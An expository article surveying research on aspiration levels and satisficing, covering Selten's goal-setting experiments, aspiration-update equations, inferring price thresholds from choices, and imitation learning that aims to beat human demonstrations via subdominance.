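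In each period, a participant chose which variables to control, from a list that included profit, quality, brand awareness and unit cost, and set a target for each. The computer then reported whether the targets were feasible together and whether there was room for improvement. Participants could change their goals and targets as often as they liked before moving on, so they were free to depart from the theory.

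Most participants pursued several goals at once. Selten reports that 92 per cent of the sets of goals participants held at the end of a period contained more than one variable. Participants whose goals let them control current profit, quality and brand awareness together tended to earn higher profits. This makes sense because a monopolist can raise this month's profit by neglecting quality or advertising, but will lose customers later. One participant chose such goals in every period and earned more than 94 per cent of the highest possible profit.

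Participants who stuck with the same goal variables also tended to earn more. These correlations don't show that choosing the right goals or sticking to them caused the higher profits, since a better understanding of the market might explain all three. But they suggest that a learner copying the successful participants would need to know which variables they monitored as well as the levels they required.

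*Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (2008), an earlier report on the experiment, found that many participants reached a "nearly stationary situation", in which their aspiration level hardly changed for several periods. A threshold inferred from a participant's behaviour in that situation might therefore have remained accurate for some time. Participants who reached it also tended to be more successful than those who never did.

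According to the theory, someone who can't raise any goal should carry out the current plan. Some participants who reached this point instead gave up an achievable target to look for a more profitable combination. They were using their targets to explore the market. That isn't surprising, since their task was to maximise long-term profit, but it means a stable threshold doesn't show that a person has stopped looking for something better.

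### Preparing for a crisis

Selten's group ran another experiment in which participants managed a financial institution for up to 60 periods. They could borrow money, keep cash and invest in two kinds of project, one riskier than the other. Participants knew they would almost certainly face at least one crisis, in which many more projects would default, but they did not know how severe it would be. On average, 14 per cent of the riskier projects defaulted in normal times and 61 per cent in a crisis.

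Sixty-eight economics students set goals, as in the monopoly experiment. One goal they could set was the highest default rate that the institution could survive. Another 68 students directly chose how much to borrow and invest, without stating goals.

The theory makes three predictions about how the first group should have adjusted their goals. A prediction that permitted every possible adjustment would always come true, so Selten subtracted the share of possible adjustments that each prediction permits from the share of cases in which it was right. His slides, *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung*, give the following averages:

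| Current targets | Predicted response | Cases in which participants did this | Share of possible adjustments permitted | Difference, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible and improvable | Raise exactly one target | 80.0% | 13.1% | 66.9 |
| Infeasible | Lower exactly one target | 77.4% | 13.1% | 64.3 |
| Feasible but not improvable | Go on to the next period | 85.9% | 6.2% | 79.7 |

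This is good evidence that people usually change one target at a time. But the predictions don't specify which target people will change or by how much, so their success doesn't show that people have a stable urgency order or that a learner could discover it. The participants also had a computer that correctly showed them what was feasible, whereas people outside the laboratory often have to find this out by failing.

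Stating goals seems to affect behaviour. Participants who set amounts directly tended to take more risk as time passed without a crisis, although the quiet periods had taught them nothing about how bad a crisis would be. Among those who set goals, average risk stayed roughly constant until the first crisis. Selten's explanation is that having to set goals made people realise they had no new information about crises.

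He also concluded that goals improved performance, but the evidence for that is weaker. About 51 per cent of the goal-setting group became insolvent, compared with 44 per cent of the other group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The goal-setters who stayed solvent earned more than their solvent counterparts, but that comparison leaves out about half the participants. The finding that explicit targets kept behaviour steadier is more useful for learning thresholds. A learner trained only on the other group's direct decisions might have inferred a growing appetite for risk.

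Some people also build a retreat into their plans. In Rosenfeld and Kraus's television-buying task, about 30 of the 41 programs that students wrote combined a price limit with a limit on the number of shops. These programs bought a television at once if its price was low enough. If they reached the maximum number of shops without finding one, they bought the cheapest they had seen. Rosenfeld and Kraus see this as an example of Selten's retreat, but it is rather abrupt, since the price limit stays fixed for several shops and then disappears.

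### An equation for the next aspiration

Researchers often describe the adjustment of a single aspiration with an equation based on the work of Lewin and his colleagues:

$$A_t=b_0+b_1A_{t-1}+b_2(P_{t-1}-A_{t-1})$$

A is the aspiration level, P is performance and t is the current period. The term in brackets is the attainment discrepancy from the previous period. The coefficient b₁ measures how much of the old aspiration carries over, b₂ measures how strongly people respond to success or failure, and b₀ is a constant.

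Suppose b₀ is 0, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.4. A team that aimed for 100 will aim for 104 next time if it achieved 110, or 96 if it achieved 90.

Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, compared the attainment-discrepancy model with models from economics of how people form expectations, including rational expectations, in which people make the best use of the information they have. Teams acted as the top management of simulated organisations, and the attainment-discrepancy model provided the most robust description of how they set their aspirations.

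Lant also found that the teams' aspirations tended to be optimistic, which the equation can represent with a positive constant. If b₀ is 2 in the example above, the team will aim for 106 after achieving 110 and for 98 after achieving 90, so success raises the goal by more than an equal failure lowers it. If performance then stays at 100, the aspiration will settle at 105, where the constant adds 2 each period and the shortfall of 5 subtracts 2. The team will keep missing its goal without lowering it to 100.

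However, a positive constant does not by itself show optimism, because its meaning depends on b₁. Suppose b₁ is 0.9, so that a tenth of the old aspiration fades each period, while b₂ is still 0.4. With performance steady at 100, a constant of 10 is just enough to keep the aspiration at 100. An agent that estimated this equation from people's behaviour would need all three coefficients to know whether their aspirations tended to exceed their results.

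Two of Lant's other findings limit what one can infer from the equation. First, the teams didn't consistently adjust in small steps, so a formula that fits them well overall may miss sudden changes. Second, the teams' adaptive learning could, over time, lead to behaviour consistent with rationality, much as Simon suggested that an adapting threshold might eventually match the optimal one. Long-run behaviour may therefore not reveal whether people have been adapting or optimising.

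The pattern also holds outside simulations. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* tested it with a company's records and found that the previous aspiration and the attainment discrepancy both had positive effects on the next aspiration. But these results are about organisations, where managers may negotiate goals or impose them on others. The organisation theorist Greve notes that researchers understand less about how individuals within organisations update their aspirations.

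### Shoppers who get used to high prices

Van Baal applies the theory to individuals, using the reservation price, the most that a shopper is willing to pay. A shopper wants a low price, so raising this limit means lowering the aspiration. In van Baal's opening example, a woman wants to pay at most 600 euros for a refrigerator. She sees one for 800 and reluctantly raises her limit to 700. The next shop charges 1,000, and she raises it again to 750. She buys one for 720, 20 per cent above her original limit.

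These numbers fit a simple rule in which the limit moves halfway towards the lowest price seen so far. The lowest price is still 800 after the second shop, so the limit goes from 700 to 750. Van Baal's full model also allows for people to react unequally to prices above and below the limit, and to generally become more demanding as the search goes on. Van Baal tested the model in an online experiment with more than 400 people from the general population, and it explained the changes in their limits well.

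As a result, shoppers who encounter higher prices become willing to pay more, at least in the short term. Van Baal notes that sellers could exploit this, although competition between them offers some protection. A learner that treats the prices people accept in an expensive market as a measure of what they want may instead be measuring what the sellers charge.

Information irrelevant to a purchase can also shift people's thresholds. Van Baal cites experiments in which people would pay more for a compact disc when a neighbouring stall charged more for a sweatshirt. In others, drawing people's attention to the digits of their social security numbers affected what they would pay for wine and computer accessories. Copying these effects would make an agent behave more like a person but would not make it more useful.

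But a moving limit can be rational. The buyer who should stop at 789 in the earlier television problem knows the distribution of prices. A buyer who doesn't know it can learn from each price, and if the first few are high, it may be rational to expect higher prices at the remaining shops and raise the limit. Van Baal's buyer might also raise the limit after seeing the same prices. But if both buyers found out that those prices were unrepresentative, only the rational buyer would disregard them.

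### Other people's results and rising aspirations

People also compare themselves with others. Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe a standard model in which an organisation sets its aspiration by weighting its past aspiration, its past performance and the performance of comparable organisations. Two organisations with the same history can therefore have different aspirations if their competitors perform differently.

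In the financial services company, units that outperformed comparable units had lower aspirations than their own history would predict, while units that lagged had higher ones. The study's interpretation is that managers expected similar units to perform similarly and tried to reduce the differences between them.

Among individuals, comparison can push aspirations in either direction. Vogt and colleagues surveyed 188 users of LinkedIn, a networking site where people mostly advertise their professional successes. Heavier users compared their careers with other people's more often, and people who compared more often perceived a larger gap between their goals and their progress. These associations helped explain why some users lowered their career goals. Heavier use was also associated with raising career goals, but comparison and perceived gaps didn't explain that link. The survey can't establish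 causation, since ambitious people may simply use LinkedIn more.

An experiment provides more direct evidence that other people can raise a person's aspirations, but the effect may not last. *The time sensitivity of aspirational interventions* reports a trial at a Scottish university in autumn 2020, in which some postgraduates took part in a programme built around role models. Their aspirations seemed to rise relative to those of a control group, but the difference disappeared after a couple of weeks. Their effort also rose briefly. The evidence is only suggestive, though it fits the idea that a goal motivates a person less when their own results don't support it.

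Whether aspirations tend to rise over time depends partly on whether people respond equally to success and failure. Suppose someone moves their goal towards their latest result by 40 per cent of the gap after a success but only 20 per cent after a failure. Starting with a goal of 100, they achieve 110 and raise the goal to 104. They then achieve 90 and lower it to 101.2, so their goal has risen even though their results averaged 100.

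The evidence doesn't show that people generally revise their aspirations in the same way. In a study of athletes that Vogt and colleagues describe, those who fell short of their goals lowered them in proportion to the shortfall. Athletes who exceeded their goals set more ambitious ones, but less often. Lant's teams had the opposite bias, towards optimism. A team running a simulated company and an athlete with a stopwatch differ in many ways, including how easily they can ignore a bad result, so a bias found in one group may not apply to the other.

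### A number or a process?

People's aspiration levels behave like numbers that they revise in response to experience. In stable conditions the level may hardly change, as it did for many participants in the monopoly experiment, and a learner could then treat it as fixed. But success, failure, unfamiliar prices and other people's results can all change it, and Selten's theory implies that it may not return to its old value when the earlier conditions return.

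Psychology has no single adjustment rule for an agent to copy. In Lant's equation, people adjust one aspiration in response to past results, while in Selten's theory they adjust one of several in response to information about what is feasible. If someone's last result fell short, they would lower their goal under Lant's equation unless optimism outweighed the shortfall, but under Selten's theory they would keep it if they learned that it was feasible after all. To tell which rule a person is following, a learner would need to know what the person was aiming for before each attempt, what they achieved and what they believed was possible. The experimenters got much of this by asking people to state their goals, but a record of purchases usually contains only the price at which each person stopped searching.

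## What choices reveal about a person's threshold

Purchase records show what people bought but usually not what they turned down, and narrowing a threshold to a range requires both. Suppose a television buyer with a fixed price limit turns down sets at 905, 810 and 790, and on other occasions buys at 740, 700 and 765. Each purchase gives a lower bound on the limit, because someone with a limit of 760 wouldn't have paid 765. Each refusal gives an upper bound, because someone with a limit of 800 would have taken the set at 790. The limit is therefore at least 765 and below 790.

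Without the refusals, the learner can't put an upper bound on the buyer's limit. The three purchases fit a limit of 765, a limit of 1,000 or no limit at all. They become more informative if the learner knows what the shops were charging. If many sets cost between 770 and 900 and the buyer never bought one, the limit is probably not far above 765. But if no shop charged more than 765, the learner can't tell whether the buyer would have paid more.

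In this example, only the highest accepted price and the lowest rejected price matter, so most decisions add no information about the buyer's limit. If a buyer with a limit of 789 faces the prices in the earlier television problem, the gap between those two prices will still average about 35 after 50 decisions, because most of the 50 prices are too far from 789 to narrow it.

### Inconsistent choices

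If the same buyer later refuses a set at 750, no fixed limit fits all seven decisions. The limit may have moved, as it did for van Baal's shoppers, or the set at 765 may have had a better screen. The buyer may also apply the limit imprecisely. A simple way to represent imprecision is to give each price p a probability of acceptance:

$$P(\text{accept } p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(p-L)/s}}$$

Here L is the limit and s measures the imprecision. The buyer accepts a price of L half the time. If s is 20, the buyer accepts a price 20 below L about 73 per cent of the time and a price 60 below L about 95 per cent of the time.

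The likelihood of a limit is the probability that a buyer with that limit would have made all the observed decisions. The learner calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the separate decisions, then looks for the limit with the highest likelihood. With s at 20 and the original six decisions, the best estimate is 777, which has a likelihood of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for a limit of 740. Adding the refusal of 750 lowers the best estimate to 760, with a standard error of about 21, so any limit from roughly 720 to 800 remains plausible, a range of 80 compared with the gap of 25 before allowing for imprecision.

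The refusal of 905 has almost no effect on this estimate, since anyone with a limit near 760 would refuse that price. The most informative offers are those the buyer might either accept or refuse. A learner that can choose its offers should therefore set prices close to its current estimate.

*Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* (Sin, Seon and colleagues, 2021) estimated thresholds from this kind of decision. Participants saw random numbers between 0 and 150, one at a time, and could keep one number per round as their reward. In the first experiment, they had up to five chances and had to take the fifth number if they rejected the first four. A participant's threshold at each chance was the number they were equally likely to accept or reject.

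Someone maximising the average reward would accept anything above about 111 at the first chance, 104 at the second, 94 at the third and 75 at the fourth. The participants' thresholds also fell as their chances ran out, but were 8.5 higher on average. Each participant therefore had several thresholds within a single round. A learner that ignored the number of remaining chances would estimate a single threshold somewhere between them and treat the systematic change as noise.

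The length of the round also mattered. With one more chance left, the best threshold is 75 regardless of how many chances the round began with. In a second experiment, people's average threshold at this point was 79 in rounds that began with two chances, 90 in those that began with five and 94 in those that began with ten. A threshold learned from short rounds would therefore poorly predict people's choices in long ones. Sin and colleagues also found that participants took longest to decide about numbers near their thresholds, so a learner that recorded decision times might need to observe fewer choices.

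### Different rules, same choices

So far the learner has known that the person uses a threshold. It's much harder to establish this from final choices alone.

A commuter passes three cafés in the same order every morning and enters the first open one that is good enough. If the second and third are both good enough and open, the commuter never chooses the third, even if it is better. An observer who sees only where the commuter buys coffee would conclude that the commuter prefers the second to the third. The commuter's choices all fit a single ranking, with the acceptable cafés first, in the order of the walk, and the unacceptable ones after them, in order of quality. They therefore look exactly like the choices of someone maximising a preference. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022), citing the economist Ariel Rubinstein, notes that this is true wherever the threshold lies.

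If the commuter's route can change freely, any choices are consistent with satisficing, because the observer can suppose that every café is good enough and that the commuter entered whichever came first. Inferring thresholds is harder still for a whole population. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) considers people who agree about the value of the options but differ in their thresholds and search orders, when the observer doesn't know which options each person had.

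A learner can draw some conclusions about a person's threshold if the search order varies at random. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, assume that a person's preferences and threshold stay fixed and that every available option has some chance of coming first in the search. The person will then sometimes choose each acceptable option from every set that contains it, because they sometimes see it first. They will never choose an unacceptable option when an acceptable one is available. Given choices from every possible set of options, a learner can therefore identify the acceptable options as those the person sometimes chooses from every set containing them.

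In one of their examples, options a and b are acceptable and c is not. The person comes across a before b three times in eight, and so chooses a with probability 3/8, b with probability 5/8 and c never. This doesn't mean the person likes b more. The person never compares acceptable options, so choices can't reveal a ranking among them. When no option is acceptable, the person looks at everything and takes the best, so choices can reveal a ranking among unacceptable options.

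This method places the threshold between the worst acceptable option and the best unacceptable one, as with the television buyer, whose threshold lay between 765 and 790. But an unacceptable option will look acceptable if the learner has only seen it alongside worse ones. Aguiar and colleagues also point out that a maximiser who considers several top options equally good, and picks among them at random, would behave just like their satisficer.

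### Satisficing or paying for search?

Even with a record of every refusal, an observer can't distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser who pays for each look. The television buyer who calculates a stopping price of 789 and a buyer who is used to paying no more than 789 will refuse and buy the same sets. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the conditions.

According to Dean's (2017) lecture *Search and Satisficing*, as in the television problem, a maximiser's threshold should become less demanding when looking costs more, become more demanding when the options vary more, and stay the same however many options there are. If every option improves by the same amount, the threshold should rise by that amount. Likewise, if the price of every television rises by 100, the calculating buyer should immediately raise the limit from 789 to 889. The buyer with a habit will keep to 789 until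 experience changes it. Both may end up with similar limits, so their first purchases after the change distinguish them better than later ones.

A slow response is not proof of satisficing, though, since a maximiser who has to learn the distribution of prices would also adjust gradually.

### Recording provisional choices

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) collected richer data by recording what people would have chosen at each moment of their search. The options were amounts of money written as sums in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". The experimenters therefore knew which option was best, but the students had to work it out. Each set contained 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven operations.

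Students could select any option and change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes. The computer recorded the current selection at a random moment, unknown to the student, and payment depended on that selection, so students had an incentive to always keep the best option found so far selected. The experiment produced data on 1,066 sets from 76 students.

This makes satisficing testable. Caplin and Dean (2010) explain in *Search, Choice, and Revealed Preference* that if someone switches from option x to option y, then y must be better, and x can't have been good enough or the search would have ended there. Suppose the same person settles on x when a third option, z, is also available. Since x isn't good enough, the person should have looked at every option, including y, before settling on it, and so should have chosen y instead. No fixed ranking and threshold can explain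 both observations. Data on final choices alone could never produce such a contradiction.

The students mostly behaved as the theory predicts. For almost 70 per cent of them, more than nine in ten switches were to a more valuable option. To estimate the thresholds, Caplin and colleagues treated a switch as a rejection of the previous selection. They treated pressing the "submit" button as acceptance, unless the student already held the best option and might have looked at everything. They then used a likelihood much like the one above and obtained the following thresholds:

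| Number of options | Sums with three operations | Sums with seven operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

The rule that people continue below these levels and stop above them correctly described about 86 per cent of decisions with simple sums and 78 per cent with complicated ones. Stopping at random would have matched 50 per cent.

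Caplin and colleagues also considered other explanations. The students didn't seem to search for a fixed time, because those who found a valuable option early stopped early. They also didn't seem to examine every option and make arithmetic mistakes. A model based on such mistakes predicted that students would miss the best of 40 complicated sums 44 per cent of the time, but they missed it 81 per cent of the time.

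The estimates are limited as measures of personal thresholds because they are based on the assumption that everyone facing the same kind of set had the same threshold, and some students' choices fitted the rule badly. The estimates may also be too low, because a student who selected $8, kept looking, found nothing better and gave up would be counted as satisfied with $8.

### What the thresholds responded to

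The thresholds were lower for complicated sums, as they should be if people take the effort of searching into account. But they rose with the number of options, which the theory of optimal search doesn't predict.

The size of this discrepancy is easiest to see in a version of the experiment where only the final selection counted and there was no time limit, because the best threshold is then constant. For simple sums, the estimated thresholds were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. The values came from a known distribution in which most sums were worth only a few dollars, so we can calculate that examining another sum was worth about 32 cents to someone already holding $10.05 and 6 cents to someone holding $16.38. If the students were searching optimally, they must have valued the effort of examining a sum about five times as highly in the small set as in the large one, even though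 the sums were equally difficult.

When the computer could record the students' selection at any moment, later searching was less and less likely to affect their payment, so the best threshold fell over time. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students lowered theirs. The researchers suggest that people may be using a rule of thumb that works well enough in many settings. In everyday life, for example, a larger selection may be worth exploring further because people don't yet know what is available, and the students may have searched the same way in the laboratory.

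This is better evidence for satisficing than final choices could provide, but it doesn't justify treating everyone as a pure satisficer. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

Some shoppers may not use a threshold at all. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, describes a study of book purchases based on the browsing records of 152,000 people. A satisficer should buy from the last shop visited, unless none of the shops was good enough. A satisficer should also be more likely to stop after seeing a low price. But some buyers went back to an earlier shop, and the prices they saw didn't affect whether they kept looking. They behaved more like people who had decided in advance how many shops to visit. Dean warns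 that the data offer only a weak test, because the researchers grouped the sellers into four "stores" and had to estimate the prices at the stores where people didn't buy. But if these buyers did decide in advance, a learner could calculate a price limit for them that they never used.

### Predicting when shoppers will stop

A threshold can help predict someone's choices even if it doesn't accurately describe how they decide. *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011) tested this with 41 people who shopped in a simulation of the television problem. Each person practised until they had a clear policy, then made at least 20 more purchases. A program called C4.5 used each person's record to build a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that predict when the person will buy.

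Of the 41 people, 30 had rules that combined a price limit with a number of shops after which they abandoned that limit, as did most of the students' programs. Ten had rules based only on price, and one had a rule based only on the number of shops. Nobody followed the optimal rule of buying below 789.

Shoppers who give up searching may pay more than their limit, which complicates the simple bounds on it. Suppose a shopper with a limit of 700 sees prices of 850, 820, 900, 870 and 830, then returns to buy the set at 820. A learner that counted this as an ordinary acceptance would put the limit at 820 or more. To avoid the mistake, it needs a record showing that the shopper had already passed over that price and how many shops they had visited.

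Rosenfeld and Kraus then pooled everyone's records, which contained almost 5,000 decisions to buy or continue. People continued in 78.56 per cent of cases, so a model could achieve that accuracy by always predicting another visit. A decision tree trained on all the data did better, and a single price limit of 767, calculated by averaging the prices at which people stopped in 50 purchases, was nearly as accurate as the tree. The researchers also calculated limits from five samples of only ten purchases each, and the least accurate of these limits still predicted 81.92 per cent of decisions correctly. Ordinary models trained on so little data predicted that people would always continue.

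The improvement is modest, but even the least accurate limit reduced errors from about 21 to 18 per cent of decisions. The method is appealing because it needs so few purchases, provided the learner already knows that shoppers look mainly at price.

However, 767 is a poor estimate of anyone's aspiration level. People usually pay less than the most they would accept. A buyer with a fixed limit of 789 pays about 686 on average, and an average payment of 767 would imply a fixed limit of about 893. Most of these shoppers also had no fixed limit, so the average mixes bargains they took at once with prices they settled for after giving up. The average still predicts well because it separates many of the purchases from many of the refusals.

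### Predicting offers in negotiations

In more complicated tasks, people may have aspirations for several issues and revise them as they go. Rosenfeld and Kraus studied data from two simulated negotiations. In 47 sessions, an employer and a job candidate discussed six issues, including salary, working hours and a company car. In another 56, representatives of England and Zimbabwe discussed five issues connected with tobacco control, such as the size of an international fund.

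The models had to predict the value that a person would propose for each issue in their next offer. To help them, the researchers calculated how often people changed their position on each issue at each stage. They then gave the decision tree an extra yes-or-no label showing whether people changed that issue at least half the time at that stage. The table gives the average accuracy across the issues:

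| Basis of the prediction | Job negotiation | Tobacco negotiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common value for each issue | 63.6% | 53.5% |
| Better of two game-theoretic equilibrium strategies | 59.6% | 45.6% |
| Decision tree | 69.8% | 56.0% |
| Decision tree with aspiration information | 74.5% | 62.8% |
| Decision tree told whether the person would raise, lower or keep each value | 96.3% | 95.3% |

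Aspiration information improved predictions for all but one issue in each negotiation. Predictions from equilibrium strategies, which assume fully rational negotiators, were worse than always guessing the most common value.

However, the extra label records when people in general tend to change their position on an issue. It doesn't contain an aspiration level, such as the lowest salary a particular candidate would accept. The gain in accuracy therefore shows that patterns of revision help with prediction, but not that the model recovered anyone's thresholds. The last row of the table suggests how much a model could gain if it were given the direction of a person's next change. That gain isn't a realistic target, because the direction is a large part of what the model has to predict.

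A learner couldn't have worked out these patterns from how important each issue was. The size of the tobacco fund counted for half of the total score, but people changed their positions more often on other aid programmes and on a forum for future health problems. In the first two exchanges of the job negotiation, people discussed salary in 45 per cent of sessions and working hours in only 24 per cent, although the two issues came up about equally often overall.

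### Predicting a person and adopting their standard

In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus describe two uses for models of human decisions. An agent might simulate people realistically, for instance in a training exercise, or it might help a particular user choose a house. A simulated shopper should give up after five shops if real shoppers do, but an agent buying for someone has no reason to stop there if the person gives up only because they are tired.

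The difference can be expensive. Suppose a buyer's limit is 789 because each visit to a shop costs 15, and the buyer asks a software agent to do the shopping. If the agent can check a price for 1, and there are plenty of shops, it should hold out for a price of about 562 or less. It will need around 70 checks on average, and the television and the checks together will cost about 562. If the agent instead learns the buyer's limit perfectly and uses it, it will stop after about seven checks and the total will be about 693, or about 131 more.

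But the buyer might have a limit of 789 for another reason, such as having no more money to spend, or considering anything below 789 a fair price and not wanting an agent to spend hours looking for a better one. In the second case, buying at 750 is what the buyer wants. The purchases and refusals would be identical in all these cases, so the learner can't use them to decide whether to adopt the limit or calculate a new one. It would have to ask the buyer for a judgement, or see whether the buyer holds out for a lower price when checking takes little effort.

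## Imitating people who settle for good enough

A learner can sometimes do what a person would accept without learning the person's threshold. If a buyer was content to pay 740 for a television, the same set at 700 should also be acceptable, whether the buyer's limit was 750 or 1,000. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a general method. The agent trains on demonstrations of a task and tries to do better than each one in every respect the demonstrator might care about, without using the demonstrators' thresholds.

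### What ordinary imitation assumes

Most imitation methods treat the demonstrator as an expert. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the field as learning a policy from "proficient agents", mainly to replicate their behaviour. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward or cost function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be nearly the best possible, then optimises that function.

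Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both have trouble with people who settle for good enough. In the simulated task Lunar Lander, a player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. A novice who lands without crashing may be satisfied even if the flight was slow and jerky. Behavioural cloning copies the jerky flying, while inverse reinforcement learning fits a cost function that makes the flight nearly ideal, which may be one that favours jerky flying.

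One remedy is to tell the learner how far from optimal each person is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the designer declare a maximum shortfall for each demonstrator. Their algorithm keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within the declared shortfall. With enough variety in the demonstrations, this can recover what people were aiming at even if nobody came close to achieving it. But if a declared shortfall is too small, the algorithm may discard the true reward function, and if it is too large, the demonstration rules out very little. A satisficer's shortfall depends on their threshold, so the designer already needs to know roughly the threshold that the learner was supposed to find.

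### Measuring the distance from guaranteed acceptance

Shah and colleagues need no such number. They start from a list of cost features, quantities the demonstrator presumably wants to keep small. For Lunar Lander, the main ones are the squares of the craft's horizontal and vertical distance from the pad, its speed in each direction, its tilt and its rate of rotation. They then total each feature over the whole flight.

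They assume that a demonstrator judges a flight by a weighted sum of these totals and accepts it if the sum is below a threshold ν:

$$w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_Kf_K<\nu$$

A demonstrator can have several such requirements at once, perhaps one for the whole flight and another for the last few seconds, and an acceptable flight must meet all of them. The weights and thresholds can change between demonstrations, for example because the player is improving or getting tired. So changing thresholds, which make it hard to estimate a single limit from purchases, are not a problem here.

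Since the learner knows neither the weights nor the thresholds, it compares its own flight with a demonstration, feature by feature. The comparison uses a measure called subdominance, which Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, introduced:

$$\text{subdominance}=\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\;\alpha_k(f_k-d_k)+1\bigr)$$

Here f is the learner's total on feature k, d is the demonstration's total, and α is a positive number called the slope. A feature contributes nothing if the learner's total is lower than the demonstration's by at least the margin, 1/α. Otherwise its contribution rises linearly as the learner does worse.

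Suppose there are only two features, sideways offset from the pad and rotation. Both slopes are 0.5, so the margin is 2. The learner's flight has an offset of 7 and a rotation of 4, and there are three demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Offset | Rotation | Contribution from offset | Contribution from rotation | Subdominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise but unsteady | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
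| Smooth but off-centre | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clumsy | 14 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner strayed further from the pad than the precise pilot, which contributes 0.5 × (7 − 6) + 1 = 1.5. It beat the smooth pilot on both features, but its rotation was only 1 lower, which fell short of the margin. It beat the clumsy pilot by at least the margin, so that flight has no influence on training. Poor demonstrations often drop out this way without anyone labeling them.

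The average subdominance is about 0.67. It would fall to zero if the learner reduced its offset to 4 and its rotation to 3. A common form of inverse reinforcement learning instead matches the demonstrators' average on each feature, here an offset of 10 and a rotation of about 8.7. A flight with those values is better than the clumsy pilot's on both features, but not better than either of the others.

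Shah and colleagues train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with negative subdominance as the reward. The agent tries a flight, the program compares its totals with those of the demonstrations, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce the average subdominance. One variant compares short stretches of flight, called snippets, so that the agent can learn from a good approach even if the rest of the demonstration was poor. Another learns the cost features from demonstrations sorted into acceptable and unacceptable.

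### Why zero subdominance guarantees acceptance

The proof has four steps:

1. None of the terms in the sum can be negative, so the subdominance is zero only if every term is zero. The learner's total is then lower than the demonstration's on every feature.
2. Multiplying both totals by the same weight doesn't reverse the comparison, provided the weight isn't negative.
3. Adding up the weighted totals therefore gives the learner a cost no higher than the demonstration's.
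4. The demonstrator found the demonstration acceptable, so its cost was below the threshold. The learner's cost must be below it too.

For example, the learner's improved flight totals 4 for offset and 3 for rotation, while the precise pilot's flight totals 6 and 9. If the pilot weights the features equally, the weighted sums are 7 for the learner and 15 for the pilot. If offset matters ten times as much as rotation, they are 43 and 69. Any threshold that accepts the pilot's own flight also accepts the learner's.

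The argument is sound, but it depends on several assumptions. The list of features must include everything the demonstrator cares about, and less of each must always be better. For the simulated walking robot, one feature penalises slow movement, so the method can't represent anyone who prefers a slow walk. The demonstrator must also combine the features by a weighted sum, although Shah and colleagues allow each feature to pass through an increasing function first. Finally, the demonstration must have been acceptable. People sometimes produce runs that they regard as failures, and beating a failed run doesn't guarantee an acceptable result.

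Shah and colleagues describe how a missing feature can make the method fail. Suppose each step of a task adds a penalty of 10, except the step that reaches the goal, which adds nothing. A person reaches the goal after four penalised steps, for a total of 40. A slower policy takes six, for a total of 60. A policy that crashes on its third step totals only 30, so training favours the crash. With a slope of 0.1, the crash has a subdominance of zero, so the theorem would imply that it is acceptable to the person who reached the goal.

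They address this by adding a fixed cost for each step missing from a short run. If all three runs are extended to seven steps at 10 per missing step, the person's run and the slower success both cost 60 and the crash costs 70. The crash is now the worst of the three, but the person no longer gets credit for being quicker. Shah and colleagues compare the problem to reward gaming and blame a mismatch between the features and the task. So the method removes the need to know people's thresholds, but the designer still has to choose the right things to measure.

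### Predicting acceptance of new demonstrations

A policy that beats the training demonstrations is of limited use if it fails to satisfy the next person. Shah and colleagues, following Ziebart and colleagues, derive a guarantee by counting the demonstrations that still influence the policy. These "support demonstrations" are those the learner doesn't beat by more than the margin on at least one feature. In the lander example, the precise and smooth flights are support demonstrations and the clumsy one isn't.

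Imagine removing one demonstration, training again on the rest, and checking whether the new policy beats the one left out. If it wasn't a support demonstration, removing it changes nothing, and the policy still beats it. If it was, the new policy might fail. Repeating this for all N demonstrations therefore produces at most as many failures as there are support demonstrations. Since each demonstration left out is a stand-in for a new one, the expected acceptance rate is at least

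$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\text{number of support demonstrations}}{N}$$

If 30 of 100 demonstrations are support demonstrations, the demonstrator should find the learner acceptable in at least 70 per cent of new cases on average. A wider margin makes success on new cases more secure, but it also turns more demonstrations into support demonstrations, which weakens the guarantee.

The guarantee requires the new demonstrations to come from the same population as the old ones, so it doesn't cover a policy trained on novices and compared with experts. The proof also assumes that the achievable combinations of features form a convex set, which ensures that training finds the best possible policy. A neural network trained by trial and error may stop at a worse one, so it is better to treat the formula as motivation for the experiments below than as a guarantee.

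### Results on cursors, landers and robots

Ziebart and colleagues tested subdominance on human behaviour. Twenty people each moved a computer cursor to 300 targets, and the learner trained on 200 of the tasks. On the other 100, its movements beat 78 per cent of the human ones on every feature. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning reached 50 per cent, or 72 per cent at best when the researchers removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data.

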